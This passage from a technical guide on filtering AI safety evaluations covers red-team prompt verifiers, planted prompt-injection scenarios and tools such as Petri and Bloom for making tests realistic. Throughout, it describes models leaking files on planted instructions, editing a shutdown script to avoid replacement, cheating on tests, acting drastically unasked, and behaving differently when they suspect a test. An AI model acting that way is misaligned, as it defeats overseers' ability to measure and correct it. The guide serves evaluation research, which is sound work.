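Without the verifier, about 1.7% of the prompts would succeed, compared with about 78% of the 373 prompts that it scores 5 or 6. However, keeping only those 373 discards about 1,400 of the 1,700 successful prompts. Some of the 531 successes at score 0 may be mistakes by the judge, since a false-alarm rate of 0.6% could account for all of them.

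The verifier also doesn't measure validity. Diao and colleagues found two kinds of low-scoring prompt. One kind asks for nothing harmful, such as a Superman fan's question about the villain's strategies. The other asks for something plainly harmful, such as malware, and models refuse it. The Superman prompt is invalid, but the malware prompt is a valid safety test that current models pass.

AutoRed sends low-scoring prompts back to the attacking model for rewriting. In an experiment with 50,000 prompts that the verifier had scored 0, the first round of rewriting produced 618 (about 1.2%) that scored 5 or 6, compared with 0.37% of newly written prompts. The rewrites that the verifier picked succeeded against GPT-4o 62% of the time, compared with 6% for the originals. This difference doesn't isolate the effect of rewriting, because it leaves out the other 99% of the rewrites.

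### Checking a sample by hand

Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022) set an early pattern for human checks in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. They used language models to generate 154 test sets covering behaviours such as flattering the user and wanting to avoid being shut down. In the simplest sets, a model wrote yes-or-no questions, each labelled with the answer that would show the behaviour. More complicated sets took several stages of generation and filtering.

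Crowdworkers rated the questions highly relevant to the behaviour and agreed with 90% to 100% of the labels, in some cases more often than they agreed with labels in comparable sets written by people.

Even the lower end of that range matters when the behaviour is rare. If 10% of the labels were reversed, a model that never showed the behaviour would appear to show it 10% of the time. The check also covers only what a question means. A model that answers "no" when asked whether it would resist being shut down might still resist, and correct labels wouldn't reveal that.

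For each sampled red-team prompt, a person should review the original request, the rewritten prompt and a full answer together, because two of the six conditions can't be judged from the final prompt alone. The sample should also include some discarded prompts.

### Paired runs for planted instructions

When a scenario plants instructions for an agent to find, the filter has to establish that two different outcomes are possible. Suppose an assistant must summarise the week's emails from suppliers, and one email contains a planted instruction to send the confidential salary file to an outsider. Before using this scenario, an evaluator needs two runs, one showing each outcome.

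| Run | Required result | Faults it exposes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An agent does the legitimate task, with the planted text removed | the task check passes and the harm check stays negative | a task that can't be done, or a harm check that reacts to permitted work |
| A script or agent sends the salary file on purpose, using the tools supplied | the harm check turns positive | a missing file, a missing tool, or a harm check that misses the leak |

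Without the second run, a perfect safety score is not evidence of safety, and partial results can look stronger than they are. Zero leaks in 100 independent scenarios gives a 95% upper bound of about 3% on the leak rate. If the leak was impossible in 60 of them, only the other 40 count, and the bound rises to about 7%.

*AgentDojo* (2024) is the classic example of this design. It has separate success checks for the user's task and the attacker's, and it can run the user's task without an attack. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), AgentDojo also gives the agent each attacker task as an ordinary user request. If the agent completes it, the tools are sufficient for the task.

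If the agent refuses that request, though, the result doesn't show whether the tools can carry it out. Running a fixed sequence of tool calls avoids this problem, just as replaying a reference solution does for an ordinary task. *PIPES* (2026), which builds attacks on tasks from the VitaBench benchmark, requires every attack goal to come with such a sequence. It drops tasks for which it can't find a validated combination of a goal and a place to hide the attack.

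AutoRedClaw is a more recent example of the whole process. It generates the legitimate task, the attack, and the files and web pages that both need. The legitimate task must remain achievable when the malicious instructions are removed, and each task has its own check on the final state. The pipeline then runs the scenarios on an OpenClaw agent to select the feasible ones. More than 30% of its attempts produce an effective attack, at less than 10 cents per success.

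The paired runs don't test whether the agent would ever read the planted text. If the supplier's email is on the second page of the inbox and the agent reads only the first, the attack never happens. For tasks from another benchmark, AgentDyn, *PIPES* repeats the tool calls from a normal run with a unique marker in every place where an attack could go. It then puts the attack where a marker came back in a tool response, because the agent receives the text in that place.

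The harm check also needs to flag unauthorised actions by the agent and nothing else. *SkillLifeBench* (2026) verifies that each attack goal goes beyond what the user authorised, and it tests the task and harm checks on positive and negative examples. The banking scenarios in *GreyZone* (2026), by Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, record the existing transactions only after the attacker has planted the malicious material, so that the check doesn't count the attacker's own records as the agent's actions.

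GreyZone also reports failed runs separately from completed runs without a violation. An agent that times out before opening the email hasn't resisted the attack, and weak agents can look safe because they fail in this way. The completion rate for the legitimate task should therefore be reported with the attack success rate.

### Keeping only the attacks that worked

Skipping most of these filters and keeping only the prompts that succeeded against some model saves work, but it ties the set to that model. A genuine success does show that the prompt is clear enough to act on and that harm is possible.

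Suppose models A and B each give harmful answers to 100 of 1,000 prompts, and 50 of those prompts work on both. Both models have an attack success rate of 10%. If the filter keeps only the 100 prompts that worked on A, then A's rate on the filtered set is 100% and B's is 50%, although the two were equally unsafe on the original prompts.

Real attacks show some of this dependence. When Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine models and tried each successful attack on the other eight, the attacks didn't always transfer. AutoRed-Hard, selected with the help of small models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, succeeded 81% to 84% of the time against four larger models from those families, but only 44% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude may be safer, and a shared family can't explain the whole pattern, because the rate was 82% against GPT-4o, whose family played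 no part in the selection. Zhou, Wu and colleagues warn that their system may find narrow weaknesses of one model, and that generalising from them could create a false sense of security.

A filter that keeps only successful prompts also changes which subjects a set covers. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) kept the attacking model fixed and varied only its instructions. For physical harm, attacks on GLM-5.2 succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions named the broad risk, and 5.3% when they named a specific poison. Such a filter would therefore keep prompts from the broad instructions at more than twice the rate of prompts from the specific ones, though the specific prompts may be more important to test.

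When few answers are harmful, even a judge that rarely flags harmless answers can fill the filtered set with prompts that drew no harm. Suppose 100 of 10,000 prompts draw a harmful answer. The judge correctly flags 90 of these and wrongly flags 3% of the other 9,900 answers, or 297. The filter then keeps 387 prompts, 77% of which drew harmless answers.

If the judge's errors are random, it will flag only about 12 of the 387 answers from a perfectly safe model. But if it reacts to harmless questions on alarming subjects, it may flag the same 297 answers again, and the safe model will appear to fail 77% of the time. A second judge of a different kind, or a person, should therefore confirm each success before the filter uses it.

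AutoRed is exposed to this risk because Llama Guard 2 both produced the verifier's training scores and judged the final results. On a sample of 200 prompts and responses, Llama Guard 2's verdicts had an F1 score of 0.83 against the majority view of three human experts. F1 combines precision and recall, so it doesn't show whether the errors were false alarms or missed harms. About 28% of the reported successes would be harmless answers if all the errors were false alarms, and none would be if they were all missed harms.

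Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If the judge has a false-alarm rate of 3%, a system that never does harm has a 78% chance of at least one apparent success in 50 independent attempts at a prompt. Chouldechova and colleagues compare two ways of scoring repeated attempts: a separate program picks the most promising response for the judge to score, or the judge scores every response and any success counts. On the same responses, the second method always gives a success rate at least as high as the first.

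They also argue that success rates are comparable only if they measure comparable quantities. AutoRed-Hard has an 82% success rate against GPT-4o, compared with 1.3% for StrongREJECT, a set of 313 mostly human-written prompts. But AutoRed-Hard consists of the 820 highest-scoring prompts out of almost two million, and the two sets contain different requests. The gap shows that the selection worked, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o is unsafe on 82% of any natural collection of requests.

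It is safer to keep every prompt that meets the six conditions and record which models each one has worked on. Prompts that every current model refuses then stay in the set and can show whether a later model has become less safe. If an evaluator needs a set of difficult attacks, they should select it using several unrelated models and leave those models out of the final ranking.

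## Checking whether simulated situations are realistic

The salary-file scenario can pass both paired runs and still give a misleading result if the tested system recognises that it is being tested, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*. The system might keep the file private because it detects signs of monitoring, then leak a similar file in ordinary use. Evaluation awareness matters less in capability tests, because a system that recognises a maths test still has to solve the problems, although it could fail them on purpose.

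*Realism* is how hard it is to tell a scenario apart from the system's ordinary use. None of the earlier checks measures it. A simulated office with an employee called John Doe and exactly 1,000 invoices would load and run without errors, even though it looks artificial.

An unrealistic scenario can make a system look safer than it is, but it can also provoke misconduct that would be rare in practice. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) cites tests of Gemini agents in which more realistic environments, together with fewer nudges to misbehave, cut measured sabotage to almost zero.

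### Petri and Bloom

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced an open-source tool in which one language model simulates a whole situation for another. A run goes like this:

1. A researcher writes a *seed instruction*, often a single paragraph. One seed asks for a hospital patient who believes that a doctor is poisoning them through a drip.
2. A model, the *simulator*, invents the details. It writes the tested system's standing instructions, plays the user, defines the tools and makes up every tool reply.
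3. If an approach fails, the simulator can roll the conversation back and try another.
4. A judging model scores the record of the conversation, or *transcript*, for behaviours such as deception and flattery.

Petri's documentation calls the simulator an "auditor", but its job is different from that of the auditors that read scenario files.

The tools have no stored files behind them. When the tested system requests a folder's contents, the simulator makes up a list and must stay consistent with it for the rest of the run. A filter can't build or replay such a scenario beforehand, since only the seed exists before the run starts. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* adds that the simulator generates a different environment each time, which makes repeated runs of the same seed hard to compare.

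Early versions of Petri often produced obviously artificial situations, with vaguely named tools such as `process_financial_data`. Anthropic changed the simulator's instructions to favour common tools, such as web search and email, but said the tools were still not fully realistic.

Petri is for exploring what a system might do. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a companion tool for measuring how often a system shows one particular behaviour. A researcher names the behaviour, such as a model favouring itself when it should judge neutrally. One agent works out what the behaviour involves, another invents scenarios that might bring it out, a third runs them with the tested system, and a judge scores the results.

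To check that the generated scenarios measured the right thing, Gupta and colleagues instructed models to show ten quirks and compared them with the same models without those instructions. In 50 runs per version, Bloom clearly separated the two versions for nine of the quirks. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed about as often as the instructed one. This is good evidence that Bloom can detect behaviour that a model shows openly, but a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test would be harder to detect.

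Bloom can filter out unrealistic runs after they finish. In one experiment with 150 runs of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gupta and colleagues removed those that the judge had scored at least 7 out of 10 for being unrealistic, being invalid or making the system aware of the test. The measured rate of self-favouring rose slightly. However, removing runs because the system noticed the test can bias the result. If a system becomes suspicious mainly when the temptation is strong, the remaining runs will contain mostly weak temptations.

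### Cues that belong to the test

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of cue that can reveal that a scenario is a test. *Task-driven* cues come from the dilemma itself, such as unusual authority, access to sensitive information or contradictory goals. *Environment-driven* cues come from poor simulation, such as a user who behaves implausibly or tool replies that contradict each other.

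Suppose a scenario tests whether a coding agent will resist being replaced. The agent gets a notice midway through its work that a script will shut it down, and the agent has permission to edit that script. The notice is a task-driven cue because few coding sessions include one. If the simulator lists the script in one reply and reports in the next that it doesn't exist, the contradiction is an environment-driven cue.

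A filter should remove the contradiction but keep the notice that the agent will be replaced. Without that notice, the scenario would be an ordinary programming job, and the agent's good conduct would not be evidence of how it responds to being replaced.

Some cues are hard to classify. Without permission to edit the shutdown script, the agent would have no opportunity to misbehave, but a shutdown script that anyone can edit looks planted. Anthropic counts obviously planted temptations as avoidable but acknowledges that the boundary isn't always clear. Designers can keep the permission and give it an ordinary explanation, for example that the agent maintains all the scripts in that folder.

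### Petri's realism classifier

Petri 2.0, released in January 2026, added a *realism classifier*, a language model that reviews the simulator's actions at every turn. If an action seems too implausible, the classifier sends it back to the simulator for rewriting before anything reaches the tested system.

Anthropic has since handed Petri over to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that develops evaluation tools. Meridian Labs' *Approvals* documents the classifier in version 3. The classifier receives the conversation so far, the tools available to the tested system, the simulator's proposed action, and the seed instruction. The seed instruction indicates which suspicious details the test requires.

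The classifier scores the action from 0 to 1. By default, an action that scores at least 0.6 goes through. An action that scores lower is sent back with an explanation of what revealed the test and how to fix it. For example, the classifier might flag a database with exactly 1,000 users and a contact address of `test@example.com`. Other warning signs include placeholder company names and standing instructions that are too tidy.

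Realism checks can conflict with the isolation checks, because the reserved domains that make an address safe also make it look like a placeholder. An evaluator could avoid the conflict by using an ordinary-looking domain that they own.

The classifier approves an action when it fails to produce a valid score. It also approves the action when the scoring model refuses to answer, according to the change log from Meridian Labs. Refusals are probably most common in scenarios about serious harm, so the classifier may be least reliable there. An evaluator should count these automatic approvals and review them separately.

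Petri 3 also leaves the classifier off by default. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the default run covers more than 170 seeds, with up to 30 turns per seed, and uses 38 scoring dimensions. If the user turns the classifier on without choosing a model for it, the simulator's model does the scoring and may miss its own mistakes.

### What the classifier changed

Anthropic tested the classifier and rewritten seeds together on ten models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 served as simulators, and Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 each judged every transcript. Anthropic measured how often the tested model's reasoning included a statement that it was being tested.

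| Change to Petri | Median relative drop in stated awareness, Claude models |
| --- | --- |
| Rewritten seeds | 21.7% |
| Realism classifier | 37.2% |
| Both | 47.3% |

These drops are relative, so if a model had said it was being tested in 20 of 100 runs, a 47.3% drop would still leave 10 or 11 such runs. Anthropic also developed the changes to reduce these statements, and it had no concrete evidence of how much the changes reduced models' unstated suspicion.

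Rates of misconduct stayed broadly similar for most models, but several took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. Anthropic read the transcripts and found that this was probably because some models never noticed the temptations. The new version introduced them later and surrounded them with routine material to make them less obvious. The evaluator has to check that the tested system came across the temptation, just as they would check that it opened an email containing a planted instruction.

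### The realism win rate

Counting how often a system says it suspects a test misses the cases where it is suspicious but doesn't say so. Asking a model directly whether a transcript is a test doesn't work well either. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes confidently labelled transcripts of real use as tests.

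They used a comparison instead. A judging model gets two transcripts, one from a test and one from real use, and ranks them by realism. The evaluator repeats this with many real transcripts:

realism win rate = comparisons in which the judge ranks the test transcript as more realistic ÷ all comparisons.

If the judge prefers the test transcript in 5 of 25 comparisons, the win rate is 20%. A judge that couldn't tell the two kinds apart would average 50%.

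Kissane and colleagues applied this to five scenarios in which a coding agent must fix a bug without changing the tests, one of which is impossible to pass. They ran each scenario ten times. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the simulator, the tested system and, with extended reasoning, the judge. The real transcripts were from 25 sessions in which the first author used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

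The average win rate rose from 4.6% with ordinary Petri to 32.8% when the simulator could copy from a library of real standing instructions, tool definitions and software projects. The judge flagged tests as "too clean" much less often. It flagged inconsistent tool replies slightly more often, probably because the simulator had to keep track of a more complicated environment.

The added realism had no significant effect on how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated. Sonnet 4.5 may cheat at the same rate whether or not it suspects a test, or the improved scenarios may still have been too easy to recognise as tests.

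The library helped much less with the shutdown dilemma, because the dilemma itself was the main sign that it was a test. That experiment tested Claude Sonnet 4, and the real transcripts included harmful and unusual conversations as well as coding sessions. With the library alone, the win rate stayed near zero. Rewriting the seed so that the shutdown notice interrupted a long, detailed research project raised it to 15.0%, and adding the library to the rewritten seed raised it to 19.3%.

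### Better prompts, same conversations

Language models also write differently from people, so more natural user messages might make simulations more realistic. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* tested this on five scenarios about flattery, with ten runs each. The simulator, Claude Sonnet 4.5, tested Claude Sonnet 4 and could request user messages from Llama 3.1 405B, which had been given many real examples. Sonnet 4.5 also judged the results against 25 real conversations with people in unusual or vulnerable situations, taken from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations.

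When the judge compared only the first message of each conversation, the win rate rose from 23% to 47%, almost chance, but it didn't improve when the judge compared whole conversations.

The judge's reasoning suggests why. It cited unrealistic user behaviour in 7% of cases, down from 21%, but it still often cited the harmful subject and the neat way the story developed. A real person in a crisis rarely escalates step by step towards the point a researcher wants to test. When the judge wrongly picked a real conversation as the test, it also often cited the harmful subject, but rarely a neat story. A neat story therefore seems to be a genuine sign of a test, while suspicion of harmful subjects is partly a bias in the judge. A filter that checks messages one at a time is poorly suited to finding a neat story, because the story develops over the whole conversation.

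### Critique and refinement

Ahlqvist and colleagues spend more computation on each of the simulator's actions. In their main setup, the simulator writes four versions of its next message or tool reply. A copy of the tested model criticises each version, and the simulator rewrites it. Another copy picks the more realistic of the old and new versions. After two rounds, a knockout tournament selects one of the four remaining versions to send to the tested system.

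They ran this on about 148 seeds per tested system, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the simulator. A copy of the tested model judged the finished transcripts against 20 WildChat conversations and 20 Claude Code sessions.

| Tested system and judge | Win rate, ordinary Petri | Win rate with refinement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
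| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

The same model helped choose the simulator's actions and judged the result, so part of the gain could come from choosing actions that this particular model rates highly. But statements of suspicion, which two other models (Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) scored, also became less frequent. The drop was less clear for GPT-5.5, which rarely made such statements to begin with.

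The refined conversations also drifted from their seeds. On a scale from 0 to 1, adherence to the seed fell from 0.88 to 0.73 for GPT-5.5 and by less for the other three. GPT-5.5's critiques caused its drop, because it took the purpose of the test into account in only about 9% of them, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. The win rate still improved on seeds where adherence hardly changed, so drift doesn't explain all of the gain.

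Refining the conversations also changed what the tests found. In ordinary Petri runs, much of GPT-5.5's worst conduct was drastic action that nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator. It acted this way when it had documents proving wrongdoing, had been bluntly ordered to stand down and couldn't reach a human. The refined conversations never put it in that position, and its score for concerning behaviour fell. Because it faced a different dilemma, the lower score isn't evidence that GPT-5.5 is safer than the ordinary runs suggested.

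Sonnet 4.6 scored worse on the refined scenarios. It refused open harmful requests from the ordinary simulator, but it often went along with harm that came up gradually in routine work, sometimes after noting the problem in its own reasoning. The refined scenarios were probably informative whether or not Sonnet 4.6 had recognised the earlier ones as tests.

The simulator drew out more misconduct in longer runs, where it had 235 turns instead of 30 and could try several approaches. These runs had a budget roughly comparable to refinement's, but even their most realistic attempts had an average win rate of 18% for Sonnet 4.6, versus 28% with refinement on the same seeds.

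Petri 3 also has an add-on called Dish, which Anthropic describes as running the test with the model's real standing instructions and the real software around it. The simulator still plays the user and makes up the tool replies. Ahlqvist and colleagues tried Dish on 12 coding seeds and a rephrased version of each. The win rate rose from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.1% to 3% for GPT-5.5, while the gains for three other models were not statistically significant. Dish didn't reduce statements of suspicion.

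To test the environment's realism separately from the dilemma's, they also started simulated sessions with the first messages from 50 real Claude Code sessions and compared each simulation with its original. Neither Dish nor refinement alone raised the win rate to 20% with Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8 as the judge, so these models could usually identify the simulation even when the task was real.

### How easily the win rate changes

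Judges favoured whichever transcript came second in an experiment that paired each of ten Petri transcripts about shutdown and scheming with ten WildChat conversations. Moving the Petri transcript from first to second place raised its average win rate by 30 to 43 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, and by 7 to 9 points with Claude Opus 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 described one transcript as a carefully constructed evaluation when it came first and as genuine research when it came second.

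Showing the transcripts one at a time also changed the result. When the same judges rated each transcript from 0 to 10, no test transcript averaged higher than any real one, which implies a win rate of 0%. When they compared transcripts in pairs, with the order balanced, the win rate was 28% to 45% with Sonnet 4.5 as the judge and about 4% to 7% with Opus 4.5. The experiment used only ten test transcripts and two judges from one company, but an effect of 30 points or more is too large to ignore.

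The choice of judge probably matters even more. In a separate experiment by Ahlqvist and colleagues, where each tested model again judged its own runs, ordinary Petri had a win rate of 66% with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 3% with Claude Opus 4.7. The 66% rate means that the weaker model had a wrong idea of realism, not that the tests were more realistic than real use.

The choice of real transcripts also affects the comparison. When Kissane and colleagues compared real transcripts with each other, Sonnet 4.5 consistently ranked harmful conversations as less realistic than coding sessions. A test about a serious crime would therefore rank as less realistic than a real transcript of a routine bug fix, even if the simulation were perfect.

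These problems don't invalidate the rise from 4.6% to 32.8%, because the judge and the real transcripts were the same before and after. But the 32.8% means little on its own, and a fixed cut-off would make a poor filter. For example, a scenario might win 15% of comparisons when it comes first and 50% when it comes second. A filter that required a 30% win rate would accept or reject it depending on the order. Chance adds further error. If a scenario wins 4 of 20 comparisons, its measured win rate is 20%, but the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 42%.

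A cut-off would also tend to reject the scenarios with the most serious dilemmas, which are often the ones an evaluator most wants to keep. The win rate is more useful for comparing two versions of a generator, using the same seeds, judge and real transcripts for both and showing the judge every pair in both orders. Ideally, the real transcripts should include situations as unusual as those in the test.

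### What the tested system believes

A judge's ranking isn't a direct measure of what the tested system believed during the run. The judge is told that one of the two transcripts is a test, and it can search the whole conversation for clues. The tested system gets no such hint, has no second transcript for comparison, and may have to decide what to do before the most revealing clue appears.

Ahlqvist and colleagues therefore treat unprompted statements of suspicion as a lower bound on evaluation awareness, and the ability to identify a test when asked as probably closer to an upper bound. The two can be very far apart. GPT-5.5 identified ordinary Petri transcripts as tests in 99% of comparisons but rarely mentioned being tested during the runs. Neither measure shows whether it suspected a test without saying so or didn't consider the possibility until asked.

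The upper bound also depends on the judge. A judge that is weaker than the tested system may miss clues that the system notices. Using a copy of the tested system as the judge avoids this problem, but the copy could deliberately rank tests as realistic to hide its awareness. During refinement, it could also choose actions that alert the tested copy. Ahlqvist and colleagues observed no sign of such collusion but didn't investigate it.

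If a model occasionally says it suspects a test, that doesn't prove the scenario is artificial. When Kissane and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 real harmful requests from WildChat, the models said in about 1% of cases that they were being tested. A filter that rejected every scenario in which a model said this would also reject some exact copies of real use.

The most important question in a test of conduct is whether the system behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. An evaluator can estimate this by running the same dilemma in two versions that differ only in avoidable cues, such as placeholder names or contradictory tool replies, and comparing the rates of misconduct. If the rates differ, the cues affect the result. If they don't, being tested may not change the system's behaviour, or the system may have recognised both versions as tests.

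## Combining the checks and estimating what gets through

A filter usually runs its checks in sequence and drops a candidate at the first failure. If each check always gave the same result for the same candidate and nobody repaired candidates, the order would affect only how much work the checking takes, because a candidate has to pass every check.

### Which check comes first

To keep the cost down, an evaluator can divide each check's cost per candidate by the share of candidates it rejects and start with the check that has the lowest result. Suppose an audit by a language model costs 60 cents per candidate and rejects 20% of candidates, while trial runs cost $8 and reject 30%. The audit costs $3 per rejection and the trial runs cost about $27. For 1,000 candidates, the total is $7,000 with the audit first and $8,420 with the trial runs first.

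Some checks have to come early, however much time or compute they take. The isolation check has to run before any agent acts in the scenario, and the checker has to be tested before the trial runs that rely on it.

| Order | Check | Rough cost per scenario | What it mainly removes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Read the files and remove duplicates | almost nothing | missing fields, undefined names, copies |
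| 2 | Build the scenario, test its isolation, repeat a run | computing time | scenarios that don't start, vary between runs or reach real systems |
| 3 | Replay a solution, run the null agent, test the checker on near-misses | computing time | unreachable goals, wrong checkers |
| 4 | Audit by a language model | 30 to 60 cents | contradictions between the parts |
| 5 | Trial runs | 8 cents to $4 per run | information that the agent can't find |
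| 6 | Review by a person | a specialist's time | faults that need judgment |

The trial runs can come before the audit if they are short and take little compute. In a safety test, the paired runs replace the ordinary trial runs, and any comparison of realism comes after them because it needs finished transcripts.

### EvoProbe's three stages

Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *EvoProbe*, describe a pipeline of this kind for cybersecurity puzzles. In each puzzle, an agent must recover a secret string, called a flag, from a simulated target. Every candidate goes through three stages:

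1. **Execution checks.** The pipeline starts the environment, runs the reference solution and confirms that the scoring program works.
2. **Difficulty filtering.** The model DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Preview attempts the puzzle, and the pipeline drops the puzzle if the model gets full marks.
3. **Agent-assisted human review.** Several agents compare the instruction, environment, scoring program and reference, and look for exposed answers. They also read the failed trial runs alongside the target's code, to judge whether the environment or the model was at fault. People then verify the findings and decide what to keep.

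The third stage is necessary because, as Guo and colleagues note, a passing reference solution isn't enough evidence that an agent without inside knowledge could solve the puzzle.

The second stage drops puzzles that the model fully solves. This saves reviewers from reading puzzles that are too easy to use, but it also removes the puzzles with the best evidence of solvability. Suppose 100 candidates reach this stage, 20 of them are broken, and the model fully solves 40 of the 80 sound ones. Dropping those 40 raises the share of broken puzzles from a fifth to a third. Any pipeline that filters for difficulty therefore needs a stricter solvability check afterwards.

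The pipeline generated 169 candidates and kept 66, or 39%. The design called for one puzzle per category from each generating model in each round. With six categories, eight models in the first round and three in the second, the total was 48 + 18 = 66. Guo and colleagues would have kept 66 even if all 169 candidates had been sound, so 39% is not the pipeline's acceptance rate.

### Repairing or discarding a candidate

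Repair can save much of what a generator produces. *FACET* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) generates tasks for command-line agents. Of 7,446 tasks that entered validation, 2,856 (38%) passed the first time. Repair recovered another 3,222, and the pipeline discarded the rest. Repair therefore reduced the number of candidates needed for each kept task from 2.6 to 1.2.

Repair makes most sense when the fault is in one part and fixing it doesn't change the scenario's purpose. In FACET, a program reads the record of the failed run, identifies the part at fault and sends only that part for repair. If the reference solution crashes, for example, the instruction and the environment stay as they are. The pipeline allows three attempts to repair an environment and five to repair a finished task. Guo and colleagues similarly fix small faults in the code or settings, but exclude candidates with unresolved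 serious faults.

A reported fault may not be real, so it needs confirmation before anyone changes the scenario. *VADE* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) generates tasks that require open-ended analysis in finance, law and other professions. When a reviewing model rejects a task, another model checks each reported fault against the task, and the pipeline repairs only the confirmed ones. At least 76.7% of the delivered tasks had needed a repair, and those tasks went through a median of two rounds. The most common problem was a mismatch between the question and the scoring rules, such as when the rules required an item that the question didn't ask for.

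Discarding a scenario is better than repairing it when the idea behind it is wrong, or when the only available fix would change what it tests. But discarding can leave a gap in coverage if one kind of scenario fails more often than others. *A Matter of TASTE* limits this gap with a program that first tries to patch the faulty task. If that fails, the program regenerates the task from the same sequence of tools. If that also fails, it takes another sequence from the same cluster, so the replacement still uses a similar combination of tools.

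### Repeating every check after a change

Fixing one part of a task can break another. Suppose the instruction names `report.csv`, but the file is called `reports.csv` and the reference solution opens it by that name. Renaming the file to match the instruction breaks the reference solution. FACET therefore reruns the same checks on every repaired task from a clean starting state.

A repair can also pass the checks by removing whatever caused the failure. A model fixing a failing build may delete the service that wouldn't start, along with the part of the task that used it. To prevent this, FACET gives the repairing model the original specification as well as the error. A filter can also compare the repaired scenario with that specification, since a scenario that has lost its hardest requirement may otherwise look sound.

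Making a scenario harder carries the same risk. TASTE does this by making the customer less helpful and adding decoy records, such as a flight on the right route with no free seats. It then repeats the policy review and the verifier agent's attempt, but skips the rule-based checks because the stored solution and its arguments haven't changed. However, the decoys change the database, and one with a missing field could crash a lookup tool. The rule-based checks take almost no compute, so there is little reason to skip them.

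A decoy can also be a valid solution by mistake. If the generator fails to mark the decoy flight as full, two flights meet the customer's request, but the checker accepts only one. The verifier agent might miss this because its hints may include the right flight number. If no hardened version passes, TASTE keeps the original task, which has already passed every check.

When a check's verdicts vary, rerunning it after each repair gives a broken scenario more chances to pass. Suppose the check has a 22% chance of accepting a broken scenario each time. If five repairs in a row fail to fix the fault and the verdicts are independent, the check runs six times, and the probability that the scenario passes at least once is 1 − 0.78⁶, or about 77%. A filter can reduce this risk by limiting the number of repairs and keeping one check out of the repair loop, to be run once at the end.

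### Why precision does not carry over

Of the retail tasks that TASTE's verifier agent accepted, 97% were sound, but few of the tasks it checked were broken to begin with. This precision would be lower with a generator that makes more mistakes, and the drop can be calculated using the agent's acceptance rates for sound and broken tasks.

The agent accepted 83% of the sound retail tasks and about 2 of the 9 broken ones, or 22%. It accepted none of the 8 broken airline tasks, but with only 8 tasks, the 95% upper bound on its false-accept rate is still about 31%. The 22% and 31% are calculated from the paper's published figures and do not appear in the paper.

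If b is the share of broken scenarios among those that reach a check, f the share of broken scenarios it accepts, and s the share of sound scenarios it accepts, then

broken share of the kept set = b × f ÷ (b × f + (1 − b) × s).

With f = 22% and s = 83%, the result depends heavily on the generator:

| Broken before the check | Broken after it | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 1.4% | 0.99 |
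| 10% | 2.9% | 0.97 |
| 20% | 6.2% | 0.94 |
| 40% | 15% | 0.85 |
| 60% | 28% | 0.72 |

A small change to a generator can move it far down this table. Shi and colleagues gave three versions of their generator the same 100 starting ideas. When the generator wrote the solution before the checker, 46.5% of the tasks that reached validation passed the first time. The rate was 37.5% when one model call wrote everything together and 24.2% when the checker came before the solution.

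The values of f and s can change too, because another generator makes different mistakes. An evaluator who switches to a new scenario-writing model therefore has to measure the filter again.

### A funnel of 1,000 candidates

Suppose a generator produces 1,000 candidates, 400 of them broken. Checks on form, such as reading the files and replaying a solution, remove 240 of the broken ones and none of the sound ones. The remaining 760 go to trial runs with the same error rates as on TASTE's retail tasks.

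| | Sound | Broken | Broken share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generated | 600 | 400 | 40% |
| After the form checks | 600 | 160 | 21% |
| After the trial runs | 498 | 35 | 6.6% |

The trial runs reject 125 broken scenarios but also 102 sound ones, so about 45% of their rejections are mistakes. If scenarios take a lot of resources to generate, it may be worth having a person review the rejected ones before discarding them.

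The 6.6% estimate is also very uncertain, because the 22% false-accept rate comes from only nine broken tasks, two of which were accepted. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 60%, which would put the broken share of the kept set between about 1% and 16%.

The broken share of the kept set may also be higher than 6.6%, because the broken scenarios that survive the first checks are not a random sample of all broken ones. Their files are consistent and their stored solutions work. Suppose that 300 of the 400 broken candidates have obvious faults, which trial runs miss 10% of the time, and 100 have subtle faults, which trial runs miss 58% of the time. Across all 400, the trial runs would miss 22%, as before. But if the form checks first remove 240 of the obvious cases, 60 obvious and 100 subtle ones remain. The trial runs would miss about 64 of these, so 11% of the kept set would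 be broken.

Adding a second check helps only if it rejects broken scenarios that the first one accepts. If it also accepted 22% of broken scenarios, and its errors were independent of the first check's, it would cut the 35 broken scenarios that passed the first check to about 8. If it accepted the same 35, it would remove none of them and might still reject some sound scenarios.

Published figures suggest that these shares are realistic. *CODA-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark of data-intensive programming tasks, started with 1,395 candidate questions. Its automated stage passed 742 directly and another 411 after revision. People then rejected 144 of these 1,153 tasks, or 12.5%. In VADE, experts reviewed 186 of the finished finance tasks and confirmed substantive problems in 12 (6.5%), so the rate for the full set is probably between 4% and 11%. Nine of the 12 concerned the fairness of the scoring.

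### Measuring a filter

An evaluator can measure a filter's error rates in three ways, which have different weaknesses.

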